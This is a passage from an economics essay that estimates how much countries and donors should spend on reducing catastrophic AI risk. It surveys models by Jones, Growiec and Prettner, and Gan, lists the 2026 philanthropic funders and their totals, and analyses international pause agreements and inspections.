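By this estimate, a country should spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. An elasticity of 0.01 is low. If it stayed constant, spending ten times as much would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.98%.

The elasticity and the remaining risk both change with the amount spent, so Jones also solves a fuller version of the model. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. The share rises to 29.5% if weight is also given to one future generation the same size as the present population.

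Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. In 33.1%, the best choice was to spend nothing.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it brings. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

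effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If prevention were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

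These figures come from the March 2025 version. The later version is a chapter of the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and in the chapter's abstract Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

### A problem with the units

The paper's supposedly optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Spending that share for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

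The likely cause is that the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 ten-year periods of it. If that is the mistake, the model overstates the value of survival tenfold. The quick estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, and the baseline optimum falls from 15.8% to zero. This makes sense, because a country would not spend a year's GDP to remove half of a risk when removing all of it is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. More of the simulations would also give an optimum of zero, and their average would be lower.

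A result from computer security supports this suspicion. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In Jones's baseline, the expected loss that money could prevent is 60% of a year's GDP, so the ceiling would be about 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years. His 15.8% is about seven times that.

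The correction weakens the argument but does not refute it. With the units corrected, Jones's headline figure of 15.8% is the best share for a country that faces a 10% risk of extinction over the decade instead of a 1% risk, if the other inputs stay the same. The median AI researcher also gave 10%, but that estimate had no ten-year limit and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

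Even 0.18% of US GDP would be about $50 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, though they rely on an estimate for 2020 that is badly out of date.

### What removing the whole risk would be worth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate the most that a benevolent planner would pay to eliminate AI risk. They assume the spending is certain to work, so their estimates are upper limits, and a real budget would have to be lower if the spending might fail.

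The planner would give up to 87.5% of everyone's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction at the moment AI takes over. The planner would give up at least 10% to remove a 1% risk at that moment and another 1% risk fifty years later.

The 87.5% figure depends on the assumption that consumption grows by about 30% a year once AI runs the economy, a remarkable rate that would multiply it by eight in about seven years. Giving up seven-eighths of consumption forever would then mean reaching each level of consumption about seven years late. That would be a small sacrifice for survival, but it does not show that people on today's incomes would give up anything like that share.

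Growiec and Prettner also calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in exchange for this growth. This maximum depends heavily on the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 45% with a coefficient of 1, 0.28% with 1.5 (which they consider realistic), and about 0.001% with 2. When the coefficient is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth can add only a little to a life that is already comfortable.

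The published figures also depend on how poor a person must be before life has no value. They follow from the equations if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, apparently because consumption is about $47,000 a year and the threshold is set at $1. If the threshold were $1,000 a year, the limit would be about 9% instead of 0.28%. The payment to remove a 10% risk would change less, falling from 87.5% to 75%.

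Both models also assume that the danger is real. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. If such a system gained more from trading with people than from destroying them, the risk would be lower. Misuse would still be a danger, since a terrorist with a capable AI system already wants to cause harm.

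### Whether the money works

Almost no data support the figures for effectiveness. Jones calls his elasticity of 0.01 "plausible" but does not estimate it. In his simulations, he assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, so the average of about one half follows from the range he chose. The 10 million simulations show how the answer changes with the assumptions, but provide no evidence for them.

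In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged the chance of catastrophe under business as usual and under pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations to reduce the risks. They expected these efforts to lower the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, to 9%, and from competition between developers by 10 points, to 7%. These catastrophes include disasters much smaller than extinction. The results suggest that prevention could work, but the study does not estimate what the efforts would cost, so nobody can calculate from it how much each dollar would reduce the risk.

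*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a narrower choice: how an AI company divides its computing power between developing stronger systems, serving customers and safety research. In the reference case, 5% goes to safety research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service during an 18-month period of rapid progress.

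These returns would be very large, but they too depend on assumptions about how safety research reduces risk. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgments. The model is more useful for deciding when to spend and who should pay than for estimating how much risk the spending removes.

Prevention does not have to be very effective to justify its cost, which is the best reply to the lack of data. Spending 1% of US GDP a year for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person. If a life is worth $10 million, the programme pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has to believe the programme would remove just under a hundredth of it, while someone who puts it at 1% has to believe it would remove about a twelfth, which is a much stronger claim. A careless programme could instead increase the risk, for instance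 by paying for research that mainly makes AI systems more capable.

### From a country's budget to a donor's grant

Even if the United States should spend $50 billion a year on reducing AI risk, a donor's next $10 million might not do much good. A donor can only add a little money to whatever already exists, whereas a planner chooses the whole budget, makes everyone contribute and can order companies to comply.

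In Jones's model, the first dollars do the most good, so an extra donation has excellent returns in a country that spends far too little. Real projects may not follow this pattern. An inspection agreement might achieve almost nothing until it covers every major developer, in which case the first $10 million would be worth less than the last. A donor's money might also replace money that a government would have spent anyway.

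Shulman and Thornley suggest that people willing to spend money for others' benefit can pay to draw attention to the risk and get it onto the political agenda, so that governments spend public money on it. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of persuading a government to spend an extra $10 billion. The expected increase in government spending is $100 million, ten times the campaign's cost. This is probably the strongest case for funding governance work while total spending is too low, though it requires the campaign to succeed and the government to spend the money well.

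### Whether the field could use the money

One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. If that number had grown a hundredfold since, $280 billion would still come to $7 million a year per person. Money can attract new people and pay for their training, but someone has to supervise them, and many would take years to become useful.

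Shulman and Thornley, who also argue for much more spending, allow at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. One per cent of GDP over the same period would be about 280 times as much. They also expect returns to diminish steeply, partly because each protection leaves less risk for the others to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and an early warning system could halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would lower it by only another quarter of a point.

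However, a country can give up economic output to reduce AI risk without having to find more researchers to fund. The 4% of GDP in Jones's pandemic comparison was mostly economic activity that did not take place. A country could likewise accept slower growth by making developers test their systems for longer. Companies could also give safety teams more computing power, as in Gan's model, without hiring many more people. A regulator would then have to distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable, which is difficult because some research improves both safety and capability.

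Donors can fund the policy work that makes such delays possible. But if advanced AI would cure diseases, some people would die waiting for it. Jones's calculation leaves out this harm because he assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

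## Who funds AI governance, and how much

Private funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026 for work on catastrophic AI risk, up from about $570 million in 2025. These totals are sums of the figures for thirteen funders in a digest that Manifund last updated on November 1, 2026. They include technical research, and nobody publishes a total for governance alone.

The $1.85 billion is more than 18 times the 2020 estimate that Shulman and Thornley used, but under 4% of the yearly spending that Jones's corrected estimate would justify for the United States alone.

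### Before 2025

Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched. The field was so small that most of the money went to training people and to new research centres. A $250,000 grant in 2019 supported a summer programme that students had started, with five fellows in its first cohort. The programme is now called MATS and trains around 100 researchers at a time. The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 and later gave about $5 million to $6 million a year, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly another major donor, until FTX collapsed in 2022 and left his promised grants unpaid. By 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was giving $41 million a year, and Coefficient was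 giving several times as much.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving's 2026 total in the table below comes from its own announcement. Manifund compiled the other figures from funders' websites, job advertisements and private messages, and some of those figures are its best guesses.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 | Focus | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz (Facebook) and Cari Tuna | $409M | Over $1B | Technical safety, security, training, policy | 2025 committed; 2026 commitments expected by year end |
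| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, young people | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M | Advanced AI | 2025 directed to recipients; 2026 a target |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | Up to $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | 2025 reported giving; 2026 an upper limit for all its causes |
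| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | No figure | About $100M | International cooperation in Asia, governance in Europe | Money it plans to "mobilize" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn (Skype), joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M | Extinction risk from AI | Recommended grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | About $15M | $40M | Urgent gaps | Estimate for 2025; private information for 2026 |
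| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt (Google) and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Academic technical research | 2025 awarded; 2026 an estimate |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The investor Jan Beckers | No figure | About $10M | Individuals and new organisations | One year's share of a commitment over several years |

None of the 2026 figures measures money already paid out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is probably the most reliable, because it adds up grants to named organisations.

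Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, it reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Yet in March Berger had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. If Coefficient could not foresee its own growth six months ahead, other funders' targets deserve some caution too.

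One couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, provides roughly half of all the money in the field, although other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants, and Tallinn for $34 million, about as much as the whole fund recommended in 2025. Nearly half of the fund's 2026 money, and almost all of its growth, therefore comes from Coefficient's main donor, which makes the fund less independent of Coefficient than it might look.

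The OpenAI Foundation is the largest newcomer. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work on the dangers listed in its row of the table. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

Longview has removed from its website the job advertisement that gave its $200 million target, and now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million by August. It plans to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so some of what it raises in 2026 may not reach grantees until then.

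Funders do not always give the money they announce. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, this seems not to have happened, and the foundation's website no longer mentions it.

### Why the totals disagree

At least four totals are in circulation for Coefficient's AI giving in 2025.

| Total | What it counts |
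|---|---|
| $157M | Grants for technical AI safety |
| $324M | Published grants from its fund for "Navigating Transformative AI" |
| $351M | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| $409M | The $324M plus $85M in published grants from a second fund for global catastrophic risks |

The $351 million figure is larger than the $324 million figure even though it seems to cover fewer subjects, since its description leaves out policy. Two likely reasons are that some of the security and fieldbuilding grants came from the second fund and that Coefficient does not publish every grant. Berger counts more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but the public database lists only 189 grants of any kind in the main AI fund for that year.

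Published totals also change long after the year ends. Coefficient adds old grants late and seems to move others between years or categories. The second fund's total for 2025 was $97 million in September 2026 and $85 million by mid-October. Other databases are also incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, roughly a seventh of everything the fund has given.

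The gap is much wider for 2026. By the autumn, Coefficient's two funds had published about $287 million in grants for the year. Manifund identified three more grants missing from the database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding. Adding them brings the total to about $527 million, or half of what Coefficient expects to commit, and outsiders cannot check whether the rest is real.

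Double counting, by contrast, inflates totals. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a pooled fund, which passes it to a training organisation, which then gives it to 50 researchers. All three can truthfully report giving $1 million, so adding up their reports gives $3 million, although the researchers received only $1 million. Coefficient, for example, gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025 for its work over three years, and BlueDot has since given away more than $9 million in small grants. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform, and Lightcone Commons distributes money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

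Manifund thinks these overlaps make little difference to the overall picture, and excluding BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund would indeed lower the 2026 total by only $64 million, or about 3%. Longview is harder to correct for because it mostly recommends grants that other people pay for, and those people may also give through the funds in the table.

Estimates can also conflict within a single organisation. Manifund's digest puts AISTOF's expected giving for 2026 at $40 million, based on private communications, while Trace, Manifund's grants database, puts it at $25 million.

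### How much goes to governance

None of the large funders publishes a complete split between governance and technical work. Coefficient comes closest, reporting $157 million for technical safety in 2025. Subtracting this from the $409 million in published grants leaves about $250 million, but that includes computer security, training, events and general research as well as governance. The estimate is also unreliable because some of the technical grants may be missing from the database.

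The largest recent grants that Coefficient has named suggest that technical research accounts for much of its growth. Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute all do technical research. Epoch AI, which is to receive $68 million over three years, measures AI progress and studies its economics. Policymakers use this work, but it does not propose or enforce rules. The four grants total about $308 million, and none is for drafting laws, advocacy or diplomacy. However, Coefficient chose these examples for an announcement about its technical, security and fieldbuilding work, so they are not a fair sample of everything it funds. It also reported hiring Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

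Most of the smaller funders are easier to classify. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research, nearly all of it technical. Astralis mainly funds governance, and its grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Macroscopic names only one AI programme, which is for governance, but does not say how much the programme spends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2026 round into three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Freedom received $31.2 million, the most of the three, although the fund had expected to give it $2 million to $4 million. No track corresponds to governance or technical research, so separating the two would mean classifying 115 grants one at a time.

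Funding for international coordination is even harder to separate from funding for domestic policy. Two of the nine funders, Astralis and GTR, name coordination among their main priorities. Astralis supports cooperation in Asia, including China, and GTR lists international agreements and verification. Together they expected about $110 million for 2026, but this also has to cover Astralis's work on European policy and GTR's grants for cybersecurity and other subjects. The figure also omits whatever Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spend on coordination, so the true total could be higher or lower.

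A grant can also belong in several categories. Designing a tamper-proof seal for AI chips is engineering, but a national regulator could use the seal to enforce a domestic law, and two governments could use it to check compliance with a treaty. One funder might correctly record a grant for this work as technical research, and another as international governance.

### Funders concerned with work, rights and democracy

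A second group of funders supports AI governance to address different harms. Its largest effort is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network. In October 2025 the coalition pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The total includes a pooled fund and grants that members make separately, some of which might have happened without the coalition. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, about what Astralis hoped to raise in 2026.

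The European AI & Society Fund, which began in 2020, pools money from foundations on both sides of the Atlantic. It supports European civil-society groups that want AI policy to protect people's rights and serve the public. Many of these groups worked on discrimination, surveillance or digital rights long before chatbots became popular.

These funders are mostly concerned with harms that are already happening, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants or a welfare system that wrongly accuses people of fraud. They also worry about who controls the technology and who gets the income from it. The funders in the table are mostly concerned with disasters that have not happened. If a regulator had staff for only one inspection, the first group might want it to inspect an employer that uses AI to choose workers, while the second might prefer a developer training a more capable model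 than any before.

Some of their work serves both aims. Requiring developers to report serious incidents could reveal both discrimination and loss of control, and protecting whistleblowers helps in both cases. Both groups also worry about concentration of power. But a ban on facial recognition at borders would do little to stop an AI system from helping a terrorist, and a test for dangerous biological knowledge would not help a worker unfairly dismissed by software. Adding Humanity AI's $500 million to the totals for catastrophic risk would therefore overstate spending on that risk.

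### The new AI fortunes

All of these sums are small next to the charitable money that AI companies' shares may produce. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, annual giving would be $37 billion. Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, compares this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than 10% of all American giving.

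The 10% is an assumption. At the legal minimum for private foundations, the yearly figure would be half as large, $18.5 billion, and some of the new money will not be subject to a minimum.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The seven founders own about 10% of the company, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) values their stakes at nearly $150 billion at the initial price of $83 a share. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though they could spread the gifts over forty years and still keep the pledge. An Associated Press article carried by KSL values the pledge at $112 billion, also at the initial price.

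In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic also matches the shares that employees give to charity. The fund, the founders' pledge and the matching programme together cover about a fifth of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That would be roughly $280 billion at the initial price.

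UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch breakdown that leaves out the founders' pledge. At about $95 a share, the fund would hold $80 billion, employees' pledges would be worth $23 billion, and the company's matching shares would be worth $53 billion. The last two figures depend on employees carrying out their pledges. About half of employees take part in the programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new 'public benefit'*.

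The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. The New Indian Express reports that the stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, which is about 0.2% of the stake's October 2025 value.

### Why little of it may reach AI governance

Much of this wealth cannot be spent yet. Many Anthropic employees may not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*, an automated stock report, mentions an earlier release of some shares on December 15. OpenAI had not listed its shares by the end of November, so its foundation could not sell them on a stock exchange. Shares that employees put into donor-advised funds may also stay there for years.

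The values are also volatile. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell as low as $73.85 and closed at just over $121 on December 3, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). The Public Benefit Fund's shares were therefore worth about $63 billion at the low and $103 billion at that close. This $40 billion difference arose within two weeks and is more than twenty times what all thirteen funders expected to give in 2026.

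A high share price could also enlarge the fund. TechCrunch calculates that the first extra 2% becomes possible at about $124.50 a share, and MarketBeat reported a price of $126 on December 4. An extra 2% would be worth about $43 billion at that price, but the board does not have to add it.

Even the money donors do give may go to other causes. The Associated Press found charities for global health, cash transfers to poor households and animal welfare preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff. At least one founder planned to donate to savings accounts for American children. Anthropic names labour as the first subject for its fund, building on the $200 million it had already committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. OpenAI's nonprofit has made a similar start with a $50 million programme for public understanding of AI, community projects and economic opportunity (Taylor,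 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that AI safety research will do well, as will organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. That is encouraging for the field as a whole, although research into safer models is separate from governance work.

Governance groups face special obstacles. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It also owns the fund outright, so anyone who accepts a grant to design rules for AI companies would be taking money from one of them. Other organisations may follow Astralis and refuse such money to protect their independence.

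Even so, a small share would transform the field. If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to work on catastrophic AI risk, that would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as the thirteen funders together expected to give in 2026. Nobody knows whether 5% is too high or too low. Coefficient is already helping organisations expand so that they can use the money well if it comes.

### Governments and AI companies

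Government budgets for AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, started out much smaller than Coefficient's $1 billion. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million. These are founding budgets, and current spending may be quite different. They also exclude spending on regulators and government-funded academic research.

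Public and private money sometimes go into the same project. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Counting the whole fund as government spending would include money from philanthropies and companies.

Unlike a foundation, a government institute can work with classified information and advise ministers from inside the state. But Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained.

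AI companies spend far more than the thirteen funders give. Anthropic has promised nearly $900 billion to Amazon, Google and other partners for computing power. About $70.7 billion of this is due within a year, according to coverage that MarketBeat summarises, or roughly $194 million a day. The funders' expected giving for all of 2026 would pay for less than ten days of that. These are contracts for computing rather than Anthropic's capital investment, since its partners build many of the data centres. The computers also serve customers and run some safety research, so not all of this money makes AI more dangerous.

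Governance funders do not need to match that spending, because a law that costs a few million dollars to draft and promote can apply to every data centre in a country. But they and the organisations they support compete with the companies for experts. Coefficient Giving says some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company.

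## What money can buy in international coordination

One country's law does not apply to data centres in another, so donors also fund international coordination, in which states or developers in different countries act on shared limits, inspections or information about AI. The value of making one more country or company careful depends on how its efforts combine with those of others.

### Three ways that efforts combine

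Economists usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides, as with a sea wall that lets water in at its lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution matters.

Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, gives examples of three ways a global outcome can depend on countries' efforts. Protecting the ozone layer depends on their combined efforts. One country that could deflect an asteroid would save all the others. Polio eradication fails if a single country lets the disease survive.

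Take three AI developers with safety levels of 9, 6 and 2, and assume that $1 million raises any of them by one point.

| Rule | Overall safety now | After $1M for the 9 | After $1M for the 6 | After $1M for the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Best effort | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If developers' efforts are added together, a donor should fund whichever developer can improve most cheaply. Under the best-effort rule, only money for the leader helps, unless the donor can spend more than $3 million to lift the second developer past the leader. Under the weakest-link rule, the first $4 million should all go to the last developer, to bring it level with the second. Each further point then costs $2 million because both have to improve.

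Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good least when the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone (the weakest-link rule) and most when the largest contribution does (the best-shot rule). Under the weakest-link rule, someone who contributes less than the rest lowers everyone's protection, including their own, while under the best-shot rule they can rely on the largest contributor. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

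This is reassuring for AI only if developers want similar amounts of safety. If the last developer is at 2 because it thinks the danger is imaginary, it has no reason to improve, and the other two gain nothing from their effort beyond 2. Real cases also rarely fit this rule exactly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contributions matter most but the others still count.

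### Which rule AI safety follows

A reliable method for keeping AI systems under control would be a best-effort good, provided its discoverer published it and other developers used it. A cheap way to check whether a data centre complies with an agreement would also be a best-effort good. Security is closer to a weakest-link good, because a thief can steal a dangerous model by breaking into just one of the companies that have it. A model that anyone can download also stays available however careful the other developers are.

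Restraint is harder to classify. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) in effect treats it as a weakest-link good, warning that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a less bleak result with a model in which the danger from each company adds to the total.

In Gan's main scenario, three companies each put half of their computing power into building stronger AI, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that cut this share to 0.06% for all three would lower the chance to 6% and stretch an 18-month period of rapid progress to 69 months. If only one company cut its share that far, the chance would fall to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one the common rule would produce, and it happens partly because the two rivals respond by cutting their own shares from 50% to 35%. If they had stayed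 at 50%, the chance would be about 61%.

One careful company therefore makes a difference in this model, though much less than a rule for everyone. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes the 50% share, and then sets the strength of competition so that companies choose that share.

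In Gan's model, paying for safety at every company is a poor substitute for a limit on speed. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if such audits pushed every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because companies that felt safer would race harder. With a common limit on speed as well, it would fall to 4%.

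### Why cheap inspections matter

Two rival countries face the same temptation to speed up, and no government above them can enforce a limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long they could keep an agreement to pause. In the model, the leading country is six months ahead. If it paused alone, the other would need 12 months to catch up, because copying the leader helps less as the gap closes.

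A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%. The leader could get nearly the same result, 29%, by pausing alone for a year, but after that its rival would overtake it. A joint pause can last longer, and a two-year one lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the most advanced AI safely. If each country has to get through the dangerous period separately, a two-year pause leaves the chance at 79%.

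During a pause, both countries keep building data centres, so a country that secretly restarts its research later can catch up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if it restarts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarts after one year and 5.7 months after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to find out and respond.

Inspections have to deter cheating without costing more than the agreement is worth. Let *C* be the value of cooperating to a country, *T* the value of cheating undetected, *R* the value of an open race, and *w* the number of months the other country has to respond. Inspectors who would make a finding at an average rate of *m* per month catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

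*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

A country will accept the inspections only if their cost, *η* for each unit of *m*, is no more than it gains from cooperating:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*

In Gan's example, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2, *R* is 1 and *η* is 27. With these values, both conditions can hold only if the country has at least 6.9 months to respond, which it no longer does from month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

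| Case | How long both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | Until month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| The response takes two months to carry out | Until month 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research, with checks | Until month 25.5 |
| The second country has as much computing power as the first | It cannot start |

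Halving the cost of inspections makes the agreement last almost 13 months longer, which takes it most of the way to its planned end. It also makes an agreement possible in the last case, where the countries are more evenly matched. A donor could therefore usefully fund research that lowers this cost. Because one good method would serve every country, such research is also a best-effort good, the kind Hirshleifer found people neglect most.

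Gan chose the values behind these dates for illustration. With the catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario instead, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If the danger is much lower, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, countries gain less from cooperating and the agreement fails almost immediately. Halving the cost of inspections would keep it going until month 5.3.

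At the start of the main example, a government that cheats has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that tried anyway would probably succeed. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets, which has often prevented arms control.

Better security at AI companies would help too. If the second country learned from the leader at half the rate, it would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. This conflicts with Gan's other paper, in which companies would stop racing if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which that paper leaves out.

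### Talks and expertise

Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival states held alongside official diplomacy, are cheap to fund. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere.

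The dialogues' clearest results are joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, before either Packard grant, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval. Officials can use such a list as a starting point, but it is not binding.

Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been discussing military AI since 2019, and these unofficial talks may have made the wording easier to agree on. But neither president wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and their diplomats could have agreed on the same wording without the talks.

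Donors also pay for people who understand both AI and the politics of a particular region. The Astralis Foundation raised and spent more than $30 million on more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months, Manifund reports. The grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with diplomats at the United Nations (UN) in Geneva. Any effect of these grants on a government's decisions is much harder to see than the spending.

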